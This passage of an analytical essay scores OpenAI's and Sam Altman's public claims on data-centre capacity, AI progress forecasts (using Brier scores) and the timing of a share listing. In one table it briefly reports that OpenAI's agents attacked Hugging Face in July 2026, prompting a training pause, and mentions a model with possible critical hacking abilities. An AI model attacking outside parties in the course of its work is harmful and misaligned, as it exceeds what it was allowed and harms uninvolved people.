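| Abilene, first eight buildings | 1.2 GW; projected to pass 1 GW in July 2026 | All eight, through Oracle | 0.6 GW in July 2026; 0.9 GW in September | 60% of the projected 1 GW on time; late |
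| Abilene expansion | A further 0.9 GW | – | None for OpenAI | Dropped |
| Stargate UK | Up to 8,000 chips in early 2026 (September 2025) | OpenAI would "explore" buying | None reported | 0% by the date; paused |
| All OpenAI compute | 30 GW for $1.4 trillion (October 2025) | About $1.15 trillion by outside tallies | 1.9 GW (end of 2025) | 6%; not yet due |
| A gigawatt a week | September 2025, no date | – | About 0.02 GW a week added in 2025 | 2% of the pace; cannot be late |

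The 12% figure for Stargate could be too low, because some of the capacity OpenAI has signed for elsewhere may already be running. It falls to 8% if the 10 GW refers to IT power. In dollars, Abilene's $31.2 billion is 6% of $500 billion, though this leaves out money already spent on half-built sites. A steady pace would have produced 44% by now, but data centres take several years of groundwork and most of the capacity arrives at the end.

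### Late, paused and dropped

Abilene's original eight buildings were only delayed, but OpenAI dropped the expansion that would have taken the site from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW and decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Crusoe found another tenant, Microsoft, for the adjoining land. The local economy may therefore still get much of what OpenAI had planned, but a supplier counting on OpenAI's order there would have lost that order.

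OpenAI also dropped a site in Norway, The Decoder reported, and paused Stargate UK. *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) announced OpenAI's partnership with Nvidia and the data-centre developer Nscale to run its models in Britain. OpenAI committed only to considering a purchase, writing that it "will explore offtake" of up to 8,000 AI chips in the first quarter of 2026, with the potential for 31,000 later. The project rested on a memorandum of understanding with the British government, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*.

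It was also small, at 8,000 chips. Abilene's first building holds about 50,000 comparable chips and draws 103 MW, so 8,000 would need about 16 MW, or 2% of the power for the whole Abilene site.

On 9 April 2026, nine days after that quarter ended, OpenAI said it was pausing the project and would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) explained that the regulation was chiefly about AI and copyright. OpenAI gave no date for a restart.

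British industrial electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project, so its price can't fully explain why the company paused the project seven months later. OpenAI's approach to spending had changed in the meantime, and Bloomberg connected the pause to the company's efforts to rein in spending before a share listing. Still, electricity is a real obstacle in Britain. Microsoft left a British AI data-centre project the following October because of delays in getting power, according to *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026). OpenAI's stated reasons were probably true, but they would have mattered less to a company that had signed a contract.

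### Did OpenAI cut the $1.4 trillion plan?

Altman called the $1.4 trillion plan a commitment in October 2025, but he was more cautious in his post of 6 November. He wrote that OpenAI was "looking at commitments" of about that size over eight years (techpartner.news, *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout*, 2025). Many people still described the spending as committed. Senator Warren's office (2026), for example, wrote in January that the company "has committed to spending nearly $1.4 trillion".

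The following month, OpenAI was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, according to Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*. That looks like a cut of more than half. But the two figures cover different periods, and companies that are growing fast spend most in the later years. If spending grows at a rate g each year, the share of an eight-year total that falls in the first five years is

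((1 + g)⁵ − 1) / ((1 + g)⁸ − 1)

If spending grows 20% a year, 45% of the $1.4 trillion planned by 2033 would be spent by the end of 2030, or about $630 billion. So OpenAI could have given investors the $600 billion figure without changing its plan. If spending is flat, the share is 62.5%, or $875 billion, and $600 billion would be a cut of nearly a third. Altman never published a yearly schedule, so an outsider can't tell how much of the "cut" was real.

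The latest available figure, from a July 2026 presentation, put compute and infrastructure spending at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, 43% above February's figure, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), which drew on a Financial Times report. Stan warns that "infrastructure" may cover more than the earlier figure did. If the categories match and spending grows at 20% a year, total spending would reach about $1.9 trillion by 2033, well above the total that caused alarm in 2025.

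Even so, OpenAI lowered its forecast of negative free cash flow for the period from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July, partly because partners finance much of the construction. The plan also assumes that revenue will grow from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 77% a year. Friar wrote in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that technical and commercial milestones help determine when projects advance. The $856 billion is therefore best read as spending that depends on revenue growing nearly tenfold.

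Some of the spending is less flexible. OpenAI has agreed to pay Oracle $60 billion a year from 2027 to 2031, Amazon's cloud business $38 billion over seven years, and the cloud company CoreWeave $22.4 billion through 2029, according to Capacity's *OpenAI's IPO is the largest compute procurement vehicle in corporate history*. Most of that total is the $300 billion for Oracle, and those payments have not begun. The investor Tomasz Tunguz also arrived at $1.15 trillion for all suppliers between 2025 and 2035, but he had to estimate parts of the schedule. For instance, Microsoft's $250 billion contract has no public end date, so he assumed seven years.

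### A gigawatt a week

Altman had written about this aim in *Abundant Intelligence* in September 2025, a month before he spoke of it on a livestream. He described "a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week". He acknowledged the difficulty and expected the work to take years, but gave no date.

OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in 2025 to about 1.9 GW, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026). That is an increase of around 1.3 GW, or 24 MW a week. Altman's factory would add capacity about 40 times faster. Converge Digest's *OpenAI targets 30GW AI compute buildout by 2030* described a company graphic with 30 GW in 2030. Reaching that target from 1.9 GW would take an average of about 108 MW a week, or growth of 74% a year, which is also much slower than the factory. The target is less fanciful than it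 sounds because OpenAI's capacity had been growing by about 200% a year, although it is easier to triple capacity from a small base.

By July 2026, Friar was using Altman's phrase with a different emphasis. "The objective is not to build the most infrastructure," she wrote, but to have the right capacity at the right time. She added that OpenAI could own that capacity, partner with others or buy it. Her post did not rule out a gigawatt a week, but it offered little encouragement to suppliers who had planned for it.

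### A guide to direction, or a way to bring in partners?

Some people read Altman's large numbers as a rough guide to where OpenAI is heading. If they are right, its contracts and working capacity will probably keep rising even when individual figures prove wrong, and the company will probably give up other things to get compute. Others read the numbers as a bargaining tool for attracting suppliers and lenders. If they are right, OpenAI will probably quote its largest figures to people whose money or factories it needs and smaller ones to people who worry about its spending. Its partners will probably carry most of the early cost, and OpenAI will probably drop loosely agreed projects when money is short.

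OpenAI's overall growth fits the view that Altman's words predict the company's direction. So do its decisions in March 2026. Altman told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale", The Information reported. He had limited attention and chose to give it to the infrastructure he had been talking about. At the same time, OpenAI closed the mobile app for Sora, its video generator, which employees had complained was using up computing resources. Disney then abandoned a planned $1 billion investment. OpenAI would have had less reason to make these sacrifices if it had only wanted to sound large.

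OpenAI also kept signing new deals. In July it planned a 3.2 GW data centre in Georgia for $30 billion (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*). That is about $9 billion per gigawatt, so the sum probably excludes most of the chips. In August it leased a 10 GW campus from a SoftBank subsidiary (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The campus's stated capacity is larger than that of the seven original sites combined, and more than ten times the 0.9 GW OpenAI dropped at Abilene.

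The bargaining reading explains other facts better. OpenAI gave the $600 billion figure to investors during a funding round, when restraint was attractive, and prepared the $856 billion presentation for a computing deal, when it helped to show large plans. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI also raised its forecast for 2030 revenue by a quarter between the two, and a company that expects more sales needs more computers. The financing is stronger evidence. Partners own the buildings and chips, and Nvidia offered to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI while OpenAI agreed to fill at least 10 GW of data centres with Nvidia's chips. Warren's office called such partnerships "often circular". A supplier that funds its customer's orders takes on much of the risk that the customer's forecast is wrong.

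The two readings overlap, since a large forecast can come true because people believe it. A turbine maker expands only if it expects orders, and a lender who trusts the forecast supplies the money needed to meet it. The readings differ most on what OpenAI does when a particular project gets harder. The record on that point favours the bargaining reading, as OpenAI gave up Norway, the British chips and the Abilene expansion without, as far as is known, breaking a binding purchase contract. The direction reading has done well for the company as a whole. Altman's totals have been good grounds for expecting OpenAI to want much more compute, though they are weak evidence that it will take a particular building until the lease is signed.

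Two claims about chips for OpenAI have deadlines at the end of December 2026. NVIDIA said the first gigawatt of its new Vera Rubin systems for OpenAI would start producing output in the second half of the year, and OpenAI's purchase of 6 GW of chips from AMD, a rival chipmaker, was to begin with a 1 GW deployment in the same months. Both claims are loosely worded, so a few working racks could count as a start. The suppliers' next reports to investors should give a better idea of how many megawatts they delivered.

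## Scoring Altman's forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are harder to check than claims about data centres, which satellites can photograph. Altman usually makes such forecasts with words like "may" and "likely" instead of percentages, so his supporters and critics can often both claim that events proved them right. Scoring the forecasts makes each side state its assumptions, though it won't settle every argument.

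### How to score a loose forecast

The scorer first copies down the forecast's exact words and date, because people tend to remember forecasts as firmer or vaguer than they were. The scorer then writes a resolution rule, ideally before knowing the result. This rule defines what would count as the forecast coming true by a given deadline.

The scorer then has to convert the hedge into a range of probabilities. "Likely" could reasonably mean anything from 0.55 to 0.8. "May" is harder to convert because it is compatible with almost any probability. A scorer who uses 0.3 to 0.6 is assuming that the speaker wanted listeners to take the possibility seriously.

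The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. In its common form, it is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. If "likely" means 0.7 and the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the score is 0.49.

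Exaggerating doesn't help a forecaster on this measure. Someone who really believes the probability is q, but announces p, can expect a score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part is the same whatever the forecaster announces, and the first is smallest when p equals q. A person who believes 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 if they say 0.7, and 0.25 if they say 0.9 to impress an audience. Anyone can get 0.25 by answering 0.5 to every question, so a forecaster should at least beat that.

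### Novel insights in 2026

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". He didn't define a novel insight. Under a fairly demanding rule, the forecast would count as correct if, by the end of 2026, an AI system supplies the main idea for a result that specialists accept as new and important.

The best-known candidate is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a computer-checked proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a colleague, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right,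 the proof is weaker evidence for Altman's forecast, because the forecast was about AI systems having the ideas.

The forecast doesn't depend on that case, though. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a leading open question in theoretical computer science. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduced a completely new construction. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We now have an AI research intern’* that an OpenAI research lead also said the company's models had helped to solve more than 100 maths problems that had been open for decades.

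So the event happened, and Altman scores 0.09 if "likely" meant 0.7, or between 0.04 and 0.20 across the whole range. A sceptic could reasonably object that the forecast was easy. A month before Altman's essay, Google DeepMind had announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a better way to multiply certain matrices, which a lenient judge could already have called a novel insight.

But Altman underestimated how large the discoveries would be. On a livestream in October 2025 with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, he said the company's systems "may" make small discoveries in 2026 and "could" make big ones in 2028. The Navier–Stokes solution was a big one, and Altman had not expected it so soon, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). A listener who took his October remarks to mean a 20% chance of a big discovery in 2026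 would have scored 0.64. The forecast is a counterexample for critics who assume that he always overestimates progress.

Altman also predicted in his essay that 2027 "may see the arrival of robots that can do tasks in the real world". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, called the passage "a bold prediction, modulo the 'may'". Read literally, it is less bold, because robots have done tasks in factories for decades. Altman presumably meant something more general, but a scorer would have to guess what he had in mind.

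### Superintelligence, AGI and agents

Altman's most quoted forecast, from September 2024, is that "it is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days", though he added that it might take longer. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, calculated that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 is nearly fourteen. Counted from September 2024, that range runs from March 2030 to June 2038.

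Almost nothing could prove this forecast wrong, because Altman said only that superintelligence was possible in that time and that it might take longer. Its arrival in either 2029 or 2045 would fit. TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI was then trying to raise $6 billion to $6.5 billion, so Altman had a reason to sound optimistic.

In January 2025, Altman (2025) wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". According to Time, OpenAI's traditional definition was "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Two weeks after the post, amid rumours that the company had already built AGI, he asked fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold, Fortune (2025) reported. The two remarks are consistent, because OpenAI could know how to build AGI without having built it. But the first claim has no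 deadline, and nobody can score it until AGI exists.

Altman has also loosened the definition of AGI. In February 2025 he called it "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. Matching people in many fields is an easier test than outperforming them at "most economically valuable work".

In August 2026, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Secretive Astra AI Can Work for Days and Invent New Knowledge* (2026) reported that Altman was predicting AGI by 2026. By mid-September, his co-founder Greg Brockman had greeted OpenAI's new Astra model with "Welcome to the AGI era". Altman told Fortune that he agreed with something close to the old definition, but warned against "too much focus on the pedantic". He has a point about policy, because a very capable model carries risks whatever people call it. But the choice of definition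 could decide whether the forecast of AGI by 2026 is scored as correct.

The one forecast with a deadline in Altman's January 2025 post was that AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. Agents did arrive, particularly for writing code. It is more doubtful that they materially changed what companies produced. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that even the median researcher at OpenAI was using coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. If agents had not yet changed a typical researcher's day there, they had probably not materially changed the output of many other companies.

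### The AI research intern

On the October 2025 livestream, Altman and Pachocki also said they wanted to automate OpenAI's own work, with an AI research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. These were goals more than forecasts, and Altman said that OpenAI "may totally fail".

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, "according to our measurements", it had reached the first goal, an AI research intern. It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman repeated the claim on stage three weeks later.

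The evidence suggests that OpenAI's models were useful assistants but needed close supervision. Constantin reported that they could complete more than a third of day-long research tasks without human help. Over the previous six months, more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Agents did very little high-level planning. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautioned that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

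OpenAI has a good case if "intern" is taken in its ordinary sense, since interns need direction and few would finish every day-long task alone. In February 2025, Altman described a future software agent that would handle tasks of up to a couple of days, need a lot of supervision and be "surprisingly bad" at some things. That description fairly accurately matched what OpenAI's researchers had 18 months later.

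The weakness is that OpenAI both wrote the September 2026 definition and measured the result. The October 2025 goal was for a system running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs that would significantly speed up human research, but the later definition covers neither the hardware nor the speed-up. OpenAI separately wrote that agents were "meaningfully accelerating" its research, while warning that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as figures such as the number of experiments. I would still count the goal as met, though a stricter definition published in advance would have made that judgment more convincing.

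| Forecast or goal | Hedge as a probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" (September 2024) | "Possible": almost anything | Due between 2030 and 2038 | None yet |
| OpenAI knows how to build AGI (January 2025) | "Confident": 0.8 to 0.95 | No deadline or agreed test | Impossible to score |
| Agents materially change companies' output in 2025 (January 2025) | "May": 0.3 to 0.6 | Probably not | 0.09 to 0.36 |
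| Novel insights in 2026 (June 2025) | "Likely": 0.55 to 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 to 0.20 |
| Robots doing real-world tasks in 2027 (June 2025) | "May": 0.3 to 0.6 | Not yet due | None yet |
| Small discoveries in 2026 (October 2025) | "May": 0.3 to 0.6 | Yes, and larger ones | 0.16 to 0.49 |
| AI research intern by September 2026 (October 2025) | A goal that might fail: 0.4 to 0.7 | Yes, by OpenAI's definition | 0.09 to 0.36 |
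| Automated AI researcher by March 2028 (October 2025) | A goal that might fail: 0.4 to 0.7 | Not yet due | None yet |

Only the novel-insights forecast beats 0.25 across its whole range. Some of the poorer scores come from hedging about things that then happened, so they reflect caution rather than hype. Four scores are too few to judge a forecaster by, especially when two concern nearly the same event.

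### What happened to March 2028

In October 2025, OpenAI's goal for March 2028 was a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent projects, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, also described an AI that could handle entire research projects by itself.

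Altman and Pachocki used softer wording in *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), writing that by March 2028 "we may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working "in tandem with our own researchers".

The June forecast is easier to satisfy than the October goal. If AI can do whole research projects alone, it probably also does a significant fraction of OpenAI's research, but the reverse isn't true. For example, if AI does 40% of OpenAI's research in March 2028 but can't run a project by itself, the June forecast will have come true even though the October goal failed. A company that can point to either wording is much less likely to be shown wrong.

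OpenAI could arguably claim that the June forecast has already come true. With 3.1 agent workdays for each human one, agents supply 76% of all workdays. Few people would agree that AI was therefore doing three-quarters of the research, since people still set the priorities and judge the results. But "significant fraction" doesn't rule out measuring the share by workdays.

One could reasonably argue that Altman and Pachocki were only clarifying. A company can aim for one thing and expect something less, and an automated AI researcher was still first on their list of goals in June. In September OpenAI repeated the original date and reported "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher, which Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, understood to mean a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

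OpenAI has kept the date but retreated somewhat on autonomy. The September post also described the researcher as working "under human supervision", which is a smaller promise than full autonomy. The change may be wise, and OpenAI has given safety reasons for keeping people involved, but a scorer should still score the company on the October wording and record the later versions as new forecasts.

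A deliberate slowdown could also delay the researcher. In September Altman said he suspected that progress on safety and alignment (making AI systems follow human intentions) would set OpenAI's pace from then on (Allen, 2026, *Axios interview*). Pachocki wrote that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns. If OpenAI has a 70% chance of being able to build the researcher on time, and an 80% chance of not slowing down too much to do so, its chance of meeting the date is 56%. A slowdown would be a good reason to miss the date, but the forecast would still have been wrong.

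Outside forecasts fall on both sides of Altman's dates. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. That milestone is more demanding than OpenAI's, and the date is earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it does so this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong forecasting record, said 2047. Both dates are well after the end of Altman's "few thousand days", but the panel answered in April and May 2026, before the summer's breakthroughs in mathematics.

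### Did Altman tone down his forecasts before the listing?

In June 2025 Altman described OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company" and used the word "superintelligence" five times in one essay. The plan he and Pachocki published a year later doesn't contain the word. They wrote about household bills, small businesses and scientific discovery, and said that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". The plan appeared on the day OpenAI filed confidentially to list its shares, and TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* suggested that the timing made it look more like public relations.

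If Altman was avoiding the subject because of the listing, he did not avoid it for long. OpenAI had published a policy paper about superintelligence two months before the filing. Seven weeks after the filing, Altman claimed that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). (The singularity is a supposed point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to foresee its results.) In September he told Axios that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon".

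The evidence therefore supports a calmer tone in one carefully prepared document, not a general retreat from dramatic forecasts. Altman also uses "singularity" too loosely for it to show a trend. In June 2025 he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon", in July 2026 he reportedly said the singularity had arrived, and in December he said the world was on the eve of it, according to *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026).

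### Do his timelines predict what OpenAI does?

A company that expected AI to take over much of its research by 2028 would prepare in ways that outsiders can sometimes see. The best evidence that it believes its forecast would be preparations that make little sense otherwise.

| What a believer would do | What OpenAI did | What it reveals about belief |
|---|---|---|
| Put its researchers to work on the automated researcher | Reportedly refocused its whole research operation on it by spring 2026 | A lot, because other research had to give way |
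| Have its staff rely on AI agents | By August 2026 the median researcher used over $600 of computing a day, at the prices customers pay | Some, though useful agents are worth having whatever happens in 2028 |
| Track its progress towards self-improving AI | Published detailed measurements in September 2026 and promised more | Some, though the figures also advertise its products |
| Slow down when safeguards fall behind | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026 | Less, because an attack like that would alarm any firm |
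| Seek limits that also bind its rivals | Altman called in December 2026 for common limits on how fast AI can improve itself | Little, because the proposal cost him almost nothing |

*OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* cites MIT Technology Review for the report that OpenAI refocused its research. This is the strongest evidence because talented researchers are scarce, and while they work on one project they can't work on others. OpenAI's huge orders for compute also fit its timelines, but it would want the computers even if it merely expected many more customers.

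OpenAI's use of computing power in August is just as informative. On 7 August it found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted where staff could run the model. Over the next week, the computing power used for experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved about 85% of that computing power to other models, and by these figures total use fell by only about 2%. That small drop is what one would expect of a company that takes its 2028 date seriously.

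Altman's goals with target dates have been good predictors of where OpenAI puts its researchers and computing power. His remarks about the singularity and "a few thousand days" help very little, since he would probably have made them whether the automated researcher was due in 2028 or 2035.

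## Reading Altman's statements about an OpenAI share listing

Statements about a share listing are easier to check than forecasts of superintelligence, because by any given date a company has either sold shares to the public or it hasn't. From October 2025 to December 2026, Altman and his senior colleagues repeatedly discussed when OpenAI might do so. Reporters learned a fair amount about the company's private plans over the same period, so an outsider can compare most of the statements with those plans.

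### Before the filing

In October 2025, Altman called an IPO the most likely path for OpenAI. Within days, Reuters reported that the company was preparing for one at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. Altman responded in November that he had no date in mind and that the board had not made a decision. At the conference where she made her "backstop" remark, Friar said a listing was "not on the cards" for the near term, according to LexisNexis' *OpenAI is not working on an IPO yet, CFO says*.

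None of this contradicts the Reuters report, because a company can spend a year or more putting its accounts in order before it picks a date. OpenAI filed seven months later, so readers who took Friar to mean "not within a few months" were right, but any who thought she meant the company wasn't preparing were probably wrong.

In December 2025 Altman said he was "0%" excited to run a public company. That describes his preference, but a chief executive who doesn't want to run a public company may still do it if the company needs the money. Fortune later cited the writer Ed Zitron's report that OpenAI had net losses of $38.5 billion in 2025 and $3.7 billion in the first three months of 2026.

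By April 2026, Altman privately wanted OpenAI to list by the end of the year, while Friar privately doubted that the company was ready, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rift* (2026). A listener who took his "0%" remark as a sign of delay would have misjudged his plans at the time.

Some outsiders already shared Friar's doubts. Despite its title, PitchBook's *OpenAI the IPO that cannot afford to wait* (2026) moved the realistic window for a listing from late 2026 to the middle or end of 2027. Its analysts thought investors would need several more quarters to see whether OpenAI could turn its huge infrastructure obligations into free cash flow. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027* added that an extra year would give the company time to meet public reporting requirements and resolve or contain Musk's lawsuit.

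### June 2026

On 8 June, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the registration statement for a US share offering. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company wrote in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026). The company had not decided when to list. It said a listing might take "a while", because some things were probably easier to do as a private company, but the filing gave it the option of going sooner.

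Those sentences are consistent with OpenAI listing at any date or never. They are short partly because the law limits what a company may say before an offering. The filing was better evidence that OpenAI was considering a listing, since drafting one takes lawyers and auditors months, and a company with no thought of listing would rarely bother. But it did not commit OpenAI to listing, because the company could shelve the draft without publishing it.

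Altman told his staff more in a Slack message, which Bloomberg Law's *Altman Sees OpenAI Going Public Within the Next Year* (2026) dates to the same Monday. He expected OpenAI to go public "within the next year" and thought many things could move the date "sooner or later in that range". The Information broke the story two days after the message.

He also said it "could be advantageous to delay an IPO" if recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems) looked likely to be fast, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026). He reasoned that the technology and the world might change in surprising ways, and that a company might be better off private while they did. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* suggested more ordinary reasons for waiting: Anthropic was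 growing faster, OpenAI was burning cash, and OpenAI could have lost ground on valuation by listing then.

On 25 June, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027. According to Ma's summary, a top consideration was the listing of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, which raised $85 billion and briefly reached a value of $1.8 trillion before its shares fell sharply. Dina (2026) collected details that emerged over the next few days in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*. Altman had reportedly turned down an earlier debut at a lower price because he wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, and OpenAI had held no pre-listing meetings with investors.

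Shares in SoftBank, which expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, fell by as much as 13%. OpenAI had written less than three weeks earlier that a listing might take a while, but SoftBank's shareholders evidently hadn't concluded much from that.

### From "2027, or sooner" to "not 2026"

Friar went further than Altman on 19 August, when she told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if business kept growing fast. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that she called the listing "another fundraise" and said the $122 billion raised in March gave OpenAI flexibility. She was only stating an intention, though her wording sounds like a commitment.

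Altman spoke to Fortune on 11 September, three days after the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. "Given everything happening with safety," Altman said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and OpenAI felt no pressure to do so. He then ruled out a listing in 2026. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, called this the first on-the-record confirmation.

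Within five days, several newspapers reported that investors had offered to put money into OpenAI at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, though OpenAI believed it was worth at least $1.5 trillion. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) cites a person familiar with the talks who said the extra money could let the company delay its listing by one or two quarters. Altman probably already knew of the offer, which would have given him a financial reason to sound relaxed about the listing.

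The private round then went badly. At the end of September, OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, Rao (2026) reported in *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round*. AI-related shares fell sharply in October and some investors scaled back, according to 金融界's *OpenAI总裁确认2027年上市* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. OpenAI cut its target to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had about $11 billion by early November and was still looking for the rest in December. A financial adviser told the Financial Times of "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026).

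When asked at a conference on 4 November whether OpenAI would be ready to list the following year, Brockman said he thought so. Kitson (2026) reported the same appearance in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. Brockman's claim is weaker than Friar's, since a company can be ready to list and still wait.

The newest timetable, reported by the Financial Times on 1 December, is the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) presented this as a shift from an expected 2026 listing, but Friar had told staff in August to expect 2027, and Altman had ruled out 2026 in September. The press has in effect announced the same delay three times, and anyone who counted each report as a new delay would think OpenAI's plans were less stable than they are. The December report narrowed the range, because "2027" had allowed for a listing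 as late as December of that year.

### How much each statement told a listener

A useful test of each remark is which listing dates a listener could rule out after hearing it. Four of the nine remarks below did not rule out any date.

| Statement | What it ruled out | How informative |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: an IPO is the likeliest path (October 2025) | Nothing | Little; OpenAI's need for capital already implied it |
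| Altman: no date and no board decision (November 2025) | A listing within weeks | Some |
| Friar: "not on the cards" (November 2025) | A listing within a few months | Some |
| Altman: "0%" excited (December 2025) | Nothing | Almost none about timing |
| OpenAI: we have filed, timing undecided (June 2026) | Nothing | Little in the words, more in the filing |
| Altman to staff: within the next year (June 2026) | A date after June 2027, unless self-improvement is fast | A fair amount |
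| Friar to staff: 2027 or sooner (August 2026) | A date after 2027 | A fair amount |
| Altman: "not 2026" (September 2026) | The rest of 2026 | A lot in principle, less by the time he said it |
| Brockman: thinks OpenAI will be ready in 2027 (November 2026) | Nothing | Little |

Altman's September remark was the only public one to rule out a listing before a specific date. It was strong evidence, because a chief executive who expected to list within fifteen weeks would be unlikely to tell a magazine the opposite. Suppose the probability of Altman saying "not 2026" in such an interview was 0.2 if no listing was coming that year and 0.005 if one was. The likelihood ratio is then 40, and someone who gave a 2026 listing even odds in May would have become about 98% sure after the remark that there would be none.

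By September, most listeners knew from the June reports that the company had told its staff to expect a 2027 listing. If they were already 90% sure, the same likelihood ratio of 40 raised that to 99.7%. The evidence was just as strong, but it changed their estimate much less. The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* implied that hardly anyone had been expecting a 2026 listing by then.

Outsiders probably learned the most from the two messages to staff. Employees who own shares plan house purchases around a listing, so their managers lose some goodwill if the date slips. Friar's record here is also better than Altman's, since she correctly doubted a 2026 listing when he reportedly wanted one.

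### Five explanations for the delay

People agree that OpenAI put off its listing but disagree about why. Most of the facts they cite fit several explanations equally well. A fact favors one explanation only if it would be surprising under the others.

| Main reason for waiting | What one would expect to see if this were the reason | Observed by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | OpenAI ties the listing to some safety goal, and waits for it even when prices and accounts look good | No goal announced; the rest is untested |
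| A $1 trillion valuation | It lists soon after investors will pay that much, whatever else is going on | No, though only private investors have paid it |
| Choppy markets | Other big AI companies wait as well | No; Anthropic listed in November |
| OpenAI's own finances | A rival with better accounts lists in the same market, and OpenAI struggles to raise money privately | Yes, both |
| Freedom from disclosure | It accepts less money or worse terms to keep its accounts private | Unclear; it has taken less money, but still plans to list |

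Anthropic's listing is the most useful comparison. The company faced the same volatile markets and public alarm about AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the day Altman's interview appeared that AI companies must slow down. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, thought it was now up to Amodei to respond to Altman. Anthropic still listed on Nasdaq ten weeks later.

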